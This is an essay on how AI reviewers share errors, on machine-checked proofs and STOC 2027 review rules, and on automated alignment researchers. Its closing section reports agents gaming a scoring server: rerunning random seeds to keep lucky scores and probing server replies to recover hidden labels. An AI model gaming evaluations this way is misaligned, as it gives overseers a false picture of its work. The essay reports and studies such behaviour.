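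There is less historical evidence that too much communication harms research. Zollman and others have cited peptic ulcers, which most doctors blamed on stomach acid until researchers in the 1980s found that a bacterium was the main cause. In the usual account, a large, misleading study in 1954 had led medicine to abandon the bacterial theory. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analyzed articles from the decade before that study and found that researchers had largely abandoned the theory by then. They suspect that other historical cases of such harm will be hard to find.

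A shared AI reviewer could be worse for a field than the open communication in Zollman's model. Researchers who share results agree sooner, but they also get more data, which is why large, well-connected groups nearly always reach the right answer. A shared AI reviewer gives researchers the same opinion of their data without adding any data that could correct that opinion if it is wrong.

### Monocultures

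In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), anthropologist Lisa Messeri and psychologist M. J. Crockett compare this kind of risk to planting a single crop, which is efficient but leaves the whole field vulnerable to one disease. They describe two such monocultures. In a monoculture of knowing, researchers favor the questions and methods that suit AI tools. In a monoculture of knowers, AI tools replace people with different backgrounds and training, who would have noticed different things.

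Their example of a monoculture of knowing predates LLMs. When psychologists began running more studies online, they increasingly asked people to report their own behavior, because questionnaires are easier to run on a website than observations of behavior. Nobody had decided that questionnaires were better evidence. AI reviewers could have a similar effect on machine learning if authors learn to supply whatever those reviewers usually request. At ICLR, requests for broader experiments and better statistics have become more common. An author with limited time may run another five benchmarks rather than consider whether the problem was worth solving, which the LLMs tested by Ghosh and colleagues almost never questioned.

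Messeri and Crockett also warn of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists assume that the ideas AI tools can test are the only ones worth testing. Similarly, an area chair might see 15 detailed criticisms and assume that the paper has been examined thoroughly. Training AI reviewers on earlier AI reviews would make this mistake harder to notice, because the archive of past reviews would contain fewer examples of what else a reviewer might have said.

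Their article is an argument rather than an experiment. AI can broaden scrutiny as well as narrow it. The scientists who assessed AI reviews of *Nature*-family papers praised them for reading code that human reviewers often skip. The 21.3% critique overlap at ICLR 2027 is still far from a monoculture. A field could try to preserve variety by using AI reviewers from several companies, but this would help only to the extent that the companies' models make different mistakes.

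## Errors that different AI models share

AI reviewers from different companies are less independent of each other than they might seem. When tested on questions with known answers, their models often miss the same questions and give the same wrong answers. In most studies, the best models have the most errors in common.

### The same wrong answers

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models. Most of its data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, HuggingFace and Helm. When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices would match a third of the time, because each question has three wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with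 13% by chance.

Models from the same company shared errors more often, but accuracy could matter more. On Helm, being from the same company added about 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 14. On HuggingFace, the two effects were similar in size, at 7 points for company and 5 for accuracy.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. Test writers choose tempting wrong options, and people fall for them too. Kim and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers closer to the truth.

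Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with another complication. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them, even if their errors are unrelated. A fair measure of similarity has to subtract this chance agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

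The similarity score is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for identical ones. In their version of the score, the researchers count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and use the probability that each model gives to every option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

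Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a much bigger Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the models being marked. A judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, so choosing a judge from a different company only partly corrects for self-preference.

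### How many opinions a panel is worth

A simple formula turns the correlation between errors into a number of independent opinions. Suppose *n* evaluators score a paper, their errors all have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The error in their average score then has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* independent evaluators it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

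*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three evaluators count as 2.1 independent ones if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and as 1.2 if the correlation is 0.77. Adding evaluators brings the effective number closer to 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, but never past it, so at 0.77 even a thousand would count as fewer than 1.3.

In a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between each pair of models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

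This contrast is probably too strong. The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By that definition, three models that gave every coin toss a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without having made a mistake. Surprising outcomes would also have produced shared errors among people forecasting the same 568 events, but the human range comes from a different study.

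More recent models have also made highly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

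Adding more models to a panel of AI judges improves its accuracy little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

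Kohli estimates that a similar panel of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 judges, depending on the dataset. But the test defined the correct answer as the one most of 100 people had given, which gives people an advantage. The estimate also comes from drawing ten labels at random from the pool for each question, rather than following the same ten people across questions.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an exception to this pattern. Across 62 tasks, the errors of the two best models in its test, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the average among a group of weaker models was 0.90. A panel's effective number of independent models therefore has to be measured for the task at hand.

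The correlation must also be measured between the reviewers' errors rather than their scores. Two AI reviewers' scores will correlate if both recognize good papers, so the correlation of 0.49 between AI scores at ICLR can't be used in the formula. The same formula applies to several tests of whether an AI system is safe, if the tests can fail for the same reason.

### Shared blind spots

The effective number describes how much averaging reduces error, but an editor may care more about how often every reviewer misses the same flaw. For example, if three reviewers each miss 30% of flaws and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same flaw 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

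Now suppose that 20% of all flaws lie in a shared blind spot, where every reviewer misses them. To miss 30% overall, each reviewer must also miss one in eight of the remaining flaws. If those other misses are independent, the share of flaws that *n* reviewers all miss is

0.2 + 0.8 × (1/8)ⁿ

For three reviewers this is 20.2%, about seven times the figure for independent reviewers. For ten it is 20.0%, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot cannot bring it below 20%.

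The correlation between two reviewers' misses in this example is 0.58, close to what Hossain and colleagues measured for the three recent models. Those models may still all fail together on a different share of cases, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often a whole panel fails. A small example shows why. Reviewers A, B and C each read four papers with one flaw per paper. The table lists who misses each flaw.

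| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | A, B and C | A | B | C |
| Second panel | Nobody | A and B | A and C | B and C |

In both panels, each reviewer misses two of the four flaws, and any two reviewers miss one flaw in common, so their errors have zero correlation. Yet the first panel as a whole misses one of the four flaws, while the second catches them all.

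*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives the general proof for three or more models and also measures how often large groups fail together. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on about 2%. The number of shared failures is small, and some may reflect mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading. But the gap between the prediction and the result grew as Chen added models, as it would if all the models shared a blind spot.

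A panel's own scores can't reveal an error that all its members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for evaluators that give numerical scores. If every AI reviewer gives polished papers an undeserved extra point, the scores are exactly what they would be if polished papers really were a point better. Disagreement among the reviewers exposes only the errors they don't share, so it takes evidence from outside the panel to tell whether a unanimous panel is right or its members are all wrong in the same way.

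Shared errors do more damage when authors can search for them. If an author has an AI system write 100 versions of a paper and submits the one that a panel of AI reviewers scores highest, the panel will tend to have overrated that version. Afrin and Shihab show that, if large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the average overrating is at most √(2*v* ln *K*), where *K* is the number of versions and *v* is the variance of the error in the panel's average score. If each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of one point, the limit for 100 versions is 1.8 points with three independent reviewers and 2.8 points with three whose errors have a correlation of 0.77.

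### Different prompts and different developers

The easiest way to seek variety is to give one model several roles. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 act as a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert, and debate whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Their second-round arguments mostly repeated the first round. Ji then rewrote the roles. One version of the skeptic raised accuracy by about five percentage points, but 49 of 120 test cases stayed wrong under every set of prompts. All three copies had the same training and evidence, so debating could change how strict they were but not add facts that none of them had.

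In Kohli's study, the nine AI judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Rewording the question did not change that number, and it fell to 1.9 when the judges reasoned step by step before answering.

Using models from several developers reduces shared errors in some tests. *SynthAVE* (2026) used LLM judges to check product descriptions and found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But its 21 judges were still equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found almost no benefit among leading models, with a correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number of independent judges fell to 1.9.

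Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent, but the mixed panel can be less accurate than a few strong models. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, which doubled the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly better than the six leading models together (90.0%) but worse than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). Weak models make different mistakes partly because they make many more of them, and they can outvote a better judge.

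This drawback may be smaller in peer review, where reviewers list flaws as well as vote. If one weak reviewer finds an error that three strong ones missed, the area chair can check it, whatever the vote. But checking false alarms takes time, and a weak model may find very little. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same one-sentence prompt, caught 11.9%.

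### People and outside checks

Human reviewers seem more likely than a second AI model to make different mistakes from the first. AI reviewers of *Nature*-family papers repeated each other's criticisms much more often than they repeated people's. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that LLMs tended to name the same limitations in papers on microbes and cancer, while experts named limitations that differed from and complemented each other's. In a case study of one paper, *PRISM* (2026) found that four human reviewers together identified 14 valid flaws, as many as one AI reviewer did. Half of the flaws the people found concerned experimental design, while the AI reviewer found more about the limits of where the method applies.

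Human reviewers add this variety only if they form their own opinions. Spiro looked for signs that forecasters on the website Metaculus had adopted the models' errors after ChatGPT's release. Their forecasts moved toward the models', but no more than one would expect from people learning what was likely to happen. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also much better than the models, so they had less reason to accept an LLM's view than a rushed conference reviewer does.

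An outside check, such as running a calculation or opening a cited paper, can expose an error that every model would make from memory. To test this, Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of the numerical errors and 55% of the mathematical errors by reading alone. When it could also write and run code, it caught 91% and 71%. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, was required to retrieve the cited papers and compare them with the claims. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27%.

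The advantage on citations disappeared in machine learning, where the models' own knowledge already seemed to cover the literature. This suggests that outside checks help most where that knowledge is lacking. But an AI reviewer also has to decide what to check. Code can show that a reported average is wrong, but if no model identifies the choice of comparison group as a possible flaw, none will write code to test it. A new experiment by someone else could reveal that flaw, but it would cost much more.

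### Rejected everywhere

Shared errors can also affect decisions at different institutions. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, showed that firms can make worse hiring decisions as a group if they all adopt one algorithm, even when it is more accurate than what any single firm would otherwise use. An applicant whom one firm underrates may impress another if each firm judges for itself, but firms that share an algorithm all pass over the same person.

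Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 LLMs that rated real résumés. Each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its LLM rated highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview from any of them. When the firms used different LLMs, about 20% received none.

Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, just as some papers deserve rejection everywhere. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, firms were least successful at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same LLM. They did best when they used the latest models from several companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models. Greater accuracy can therefore make up for some loss of independence. If conferences switched to better AI reviewers, they might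 make fewer mistakes overall but be more likely to make the same ones as each other.

### From test questions to research papers

Most of these measurements come from tasks with a short list of possible answers, where the question points to the issue. Reviewers have to notice issues themselves. Many judgements about research also have no agreed answer. If two reviewers disagree about whether a result is important, neither has necessarily made an error, so there may be no errors to correlate.

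Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate shared errors by offering every model the same plausible wrong answer. They can also hide shared blind spots, because models can guess the right answer by chance. Chen gave models the same graduate-level science questions in two formats. With multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, there were 10 questions out of 79 that every model got wrong. If 50 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is less than one in a million, so a large panel will almost always appear to have no shared blind spots on a multiple-choice test. The written results are more relevant to reviewing, which is much closer to writing an answer than to choosing one, although LLMs graded those answers, which adds some uncertainty.

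The closest evidence from reviewing itself is a test by Nguyen and colleagues, in which six models combined missed about a sixth of the errors planted in papers. Human experts could review the same altered papers to show whether the models shared a blind spot or the missed errors were too obscure or trivial for any reviewer to report. If the experts found many of the errors that all six models missed, a conference would have good reason to keep people on its panels and would know which kinds of flaw to ask them to look for.

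## Machine-checked proofs and the STOC 2027 reviewing rules

Mathematicians can check some AI-written work without relying on anyone's opinion. A computer program can verify every step of a proof and reject an invalid step that an AI author and an AI reviewer would both overlook. The program can't check whether the theorem is the one people had in mind, whether it matters, or whether anyone understands the proof. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has designed its 2027 reviewing rules largely around importance and understanding.

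### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check. The projects described here all used one called Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

Proofs written for people skip steps that experts find obvious, but a Lean proof has to include them all. If a theorem holds only for odd primes, anyone who applies it to a number must also prove that the number is an odd prime. A small program called the kernel compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one. The kernel applies the same rules however the author found the proof, so an LLM's wrong guesses waste only computing time.

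The kernel isn't trained on text, so it doesn't share LLMs' blind spots, and good writing doesn't affect its results. But it can have bugs. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a recent one that could have allowed a proof of a false statement. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, outside the kernel and since fixed, that made an absurd proof look valid, although Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed an extra one. Because the kernel is small, other people can write their own versions and check the same proof with each.

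### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles took a year to repair it, working partly with his former student Richard Taylor. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts this history and describes how, in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. The proof follows a simplified version of Wiles's argument and runs to 13 million lines.

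People occasionally advised the agents on priorities, but the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents reviewed one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them. Excerpts from their reasoning in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* show that these AI reviewers made mistakes, sometimes the same one twice. On the last day, Claude canceled a multiplication from both sides of an equation where this wasn't allowed, and noticed the error. Less than three hours later, another agent objected to a lemma (an intermediate result) that Claude had approved after making the same kind of invalid cancellation. Such cancellation fails on a clock face, for example, where doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6.

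If all the agents had missed the false lemma, they would have wasted time trying to prove it, but Lean would not have accepted a proof. This is the main advantage of machine-checked proof over an AI review of an ordinary paper, where a mistake that all the agents miss can reach the final version.

The agents' platform had checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it depended on were correct. Anthropic therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single project. An outside tool confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently in another programming language, also accepted the proof.

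Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalize the same theorem, looked for signs of cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, inspected the roughly 100 lines it found, and judged cheating extremely unlikely. He had already been 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, so he learned little about Fermat's theorem from the result and much more about how quickly AI can now formalize modern research.

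### The classification of finite simple groups

A later project by the company Axiom Math found real problems in published work. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification is a complete list of them. Its original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

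Most of the problems they found were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. But 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, and the most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The Chinese outlet Huxiu reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that a 1986 argument by Walter depended on a claim that fails for one group, PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to prove a new theorem that fills the gap, and the list of groups did not change.

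This is strong evidence that formal checking can catch errors that experts miss, because nobody planted these errors and the argument had been in print for 40 years. The experts also did fairly well, since there was only about one noteworthy problem per 440 pages and none invalidated the theorem. Most papers get far less attention than the classification did, so formalizing ordinary papers might turn up more errors per page.

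Formalization is also moving quickly. Nine days after announcing the classification, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a translation of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Lean checks the statement it is given, which may not be the one the author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. The first line below states this correctly, and the second contains a small mistake.

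- Intended: for every *N* there is a *p* > *N* such that *p* is prime **and** *p* + 2 is prime.
- Written: for every *N* there is a *p* > *N* such that **if** *p* is prime, **then** *p* + 2 is prime.

The second statement is easy to prove. Let *p* be 2*N* + 4, which is even and greater than 2, so it isn't prime. In logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. Lean would accept this proof, which is correct but has nothing to do with twin primes.

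Mismatches also occur in real research. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quotes Buzzard's count that, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main result. Lean checking would also have been useful for three of the papers without code, which OpenAI retracted because of a sign error.

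The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a written proof can be wrong even if an AI's Lean translation of it passes the check. The translation might use a valid argument where the written proof uses an invalid one, and readers of the paper would then learn the mistake.

Even so, formalization greatly reduces what people need to check. For Fermat's Last Theorem, they can read one line instead of 13 million, because the statement uses only elementary arithmetic. The statement of the classification is harder to check because it also depends on definitions of sixteen infinite families of "groups of Lie type" and 26 exceptional groups. If one of those definitions were loose enough to include every group, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless. Definitions used only inside the proof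 are less of a risk, because a bad one can't make a false final theorem pass. But they matter to anyone who reuses an intermediate result. Claude proved several famous theorems only in the special cases it needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general versions.

Even with a machine-checked proof, AI systems can share an error when one writes the formal statement and another confirms that it matches what the author meant. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom's software itself translates the problem into Lean before proving it. People can compare the translation of a well-known theorem with an agreed statement, but if the theorem is new, an expert should read the formal statement and its definitions.

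### Proofs that nobody has understood

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read, criticize and reuse its proof. DeMillo and Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a response to OpenAI's release, calls the mass production of unreadable proofs a form of industrial pollution. They argue that mathematicians have limited attention and that posting a proof doesn't make it part of what the community knows.

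Correctness is not enough. Claude described its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as "not readable as mathematics", and about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof's files repeat a statement from another file word for word. But the classification shows that the social process can leave a faulty argument in print for decades, so it also needs a proof checker.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Most people already rely on authority for most theorems, and Lean's kernel is a better authority than most. But people who don't study the proof miss the idea behind it, which might help with another problem.

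People can come to understand a proof after its release. OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson's blog describes how the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, then explained it in whiteboard talks. Few of the other 721 papers are likely to get that much attention. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that most of them were hard to read even for experts, and expects people to eventually write clearer versions.

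### What the STOC rules test

STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 conferences. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. It worries about too many papers to discuss properly, more mediocre papers, and speakers who can't answer basic questions. It calls the new rules experiments.

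No author may submit more than five papers. The limit makes prolific authors decide which of their results are worth other people's time, which a proof checker can't do because it would accept any number of true but pointless theorems. But the limit only affects authors who would have submitted more than five papers, and it doesn't prevent an increase in the number of authors. Submissions doubled despite the limit, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

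The STOC 2027 rules require authors to be human and let reviewers see their names. The committee wants people to take responsibility for their work, which proof-checking software can't do for them. However, reviewers may favor famous authors, a bias that anonymous review helps to prevent.

STOC also posts every submission publicly. This should discourage authors from sending unfinished drafts, and it lets outsiders point out that a result is already known, which Lean doesn't check. It also lets reviewers give a paper to an LLM without breaching confidentiality.

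The video is the most direct test of understanding. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a 20-to-30-minute talk in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. If the 99 committee members divided the videos among themselves, each would spend about six to eight hours watching, far less than checking the proofs would take.

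Authors and reviewers may both use LLMs, as long as they say how. This rule doesn't test anything by itself, but it gives people less reason to hide their LLM use. Where nobody has formalized the proof, it also means that errors shared by the author's and reviewer's LLMs can go unnoticed. The committee expects reviewers to evaluate papers themselves and to use LLMs only for support, but it can't easily verify that they do.

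### Criticisms of the rules

In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, Gasarch (2026) asks what anyone is supposed to do with the information about AI use. As he understands the rules, the disclosure won't count against a paper, and reviewers should look for errors whether or not AI wrote the proof. One possible use is to help reviewers decide where to look. For instance, if an AI system produced the formal statement, the reviewer could start by comparing it with the theorem in the paper. But the disclosure wouldn't be of much use unless STOC gave reviewers that kind of guidance.

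The video rule has weaknesses too. An author can memorize an LLM-written script, and reviewers can't question a recording. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, yet they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That seems inconsistent with the committee's assurance that it is mainly judging the paper, and it could penalize people who understand their work but speak badly on camera. Videos also take time to make; in *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on one for an earlier conference, although that one was for the public and STOC now says production quality won't count.

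A short live conversation would be a better test, because the reviewer could ask what happens if an assumption is dropped, but it would be hard to arrange for 1,665 papers. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027. Even then, it will be hard to tell whether the rules helped, because all of them applied to every paper.

### Hiring

University departments face the same problem in hiring. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) discusses a proposal by a group of theory faculty. Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands those works, for example through a blackboard talk or a more mathematical interview.

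A committee that interviews only a few candidates can ask them follow-up questions, which a STOC video doesn't allow. Fortnow recommends the guidelines and asks why it took AI to make the field put quality over quantity. He doubts that other evidence will help much. Theorists list authors alphabetically, so a paper doesn't show who did what. Candidates will word their AI disclosures carefully once committees use them, and AI now seems to write many recommendation letters. He also worries that departments may end up rewarding access to more expensive models.

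In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts points out that asking for three papers is already common in Europe, so the first half of the proposal is a smaller change than it may seem. But the July 2026 cutoff treats candidates unequally, because established researchers can present any number of older papers, while someone who started research in late 2026 can present only three. Getting people to read the papers will also remain a problem. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked each candidate for a single paper, and he isn't sure that his colleagues always read it.

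### Which parts of empirical science have a similar check

*Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025) notes that mathematics doesn't have the replication crisis of other sciences, in which many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the work. Empirical papers make claims about the world that no kernel can derive from axioms.

Some parts of such a paper have a comparable check. A computer can check individual calculations and citations, and it can rerun the whole analysis. Researchers can compare a forecast with what later happened. Machine learning has benchmarks with known answers, which also give some alignment research an objective score.

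A result can also pass these checks without showing what the researcher meant it to show. Suppose a researcher trains a model to detect a disease in X-rays and accidentally includes some of the test patients in the training data. Anyone who reruns the code will get the same high accuracy, but it won't measure how well the model works on new patients.

There is no such check on whether a laboratory collected its data as described or whether a questionnaire measures how people really behave. Repeating the experiment can answer some of these questions, but it may take years, and if the results differ, researchers must work out which experiment went wrong. On fuzzy tasks, where competent experts disagree about what counts as success, even a perfect repetition would not settle whether the work succeeded.

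## Automated alignment researchers and how their work is checked

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Software can score some of this work automatically, which makes it well suited to AI agents. In two experiments at Anthropic in 2026, agents proposed alignment methods, tested them and scored higher than human researchers had. Many of the gains held up on tests the agents had not seen. But AI systems also did much of the checking, and the tests covered only known problems.

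### Why laboratories want automated researchers

AI now helps to build its successors. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives this as the reason to automate alignment research too, so that safety work can keep pace. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field also has far too few researchers to pursue all its exciting directions. If agents took over the well-specified problems, people could spend more time on vaguer ones that need human judgement.

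*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) outlines a more ambitious plan. Agents would help gather evidence on whether the next generation of agents is safe, and people would hand over more of the research with each generation. In the early stages, the agents mostly do crisp tasks, whose outcomes someone can verify. People choose what to measure, and the agents try to improve the measurement. People keep most of the fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a good score implies about a model's behavior elsewhere.

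Automation could also leave alignment research further behind capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that training on problems with checkable answers may make AI systems better at capabilities research than at alignment research.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Wen and colleagues built automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents that propose alignment methods, run the experiments and read the results. They had the AARs work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model teaches a larger one. Researchers can already use this setup to study a version of a problem people will face if AI systems become more capable than they are, which is how to train models whose answers they can't fully judge.

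The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. In the main task, a model sees two chatbot answers and predicts which one people preferred. The teacher labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and the student learns from those labels. Ideally, the student would use what it already knows to do better than its teacher. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

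PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that reaches 75% with only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AARs running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The AARs worked separately but shared code and findings, and they sent their predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned only a score. One of their simple methods scored 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them.

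The AARs worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight-hour days for a week would have worked about 110. The people were also tuning existing methods, while the AARs were free to invent new ones. These differences are not enough to dismiss a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

The AARs did best when each had a different starting direction, even a vague one. Without one, they soon settled on similar ideas, as Kitcher's chemists did when they all chose X-rays. They still reached almost three times the human score.

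### How far the methods transferred

The AARs could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly adapting their methods to one test set. Results on other tasks are better evidence of how well the methods work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, after the team retuned its settings, had a PGR of 0.94 on judging math answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

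The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The half-point improvement could be due to chance. Anthropic's article calls this the AARs' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, not 0.97. The method corrects the teacher's labels using the student's own preferences, which were too weak on the production data to help. The researchers suspect they measured the preferences badly. The trial is weak evidence against the AARs' methods in general, but nobody has shown that any of the weak-to-strong methods works at that scale.

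The AARs also raised their scores in ways that no one on the team had predicted. On math, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Another ran the code instead of judging it. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest, or used the scoring server's replies to work out a few of the hidden labels. The team disqualified the entries it caught.

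Some of these shortcuts also worked on the team's tests with unfamiliar problems from the same field. For example, picking the most common answer may work just as well on new math problems. A hidden test therefore exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that test.

### Ten failures with existing tests

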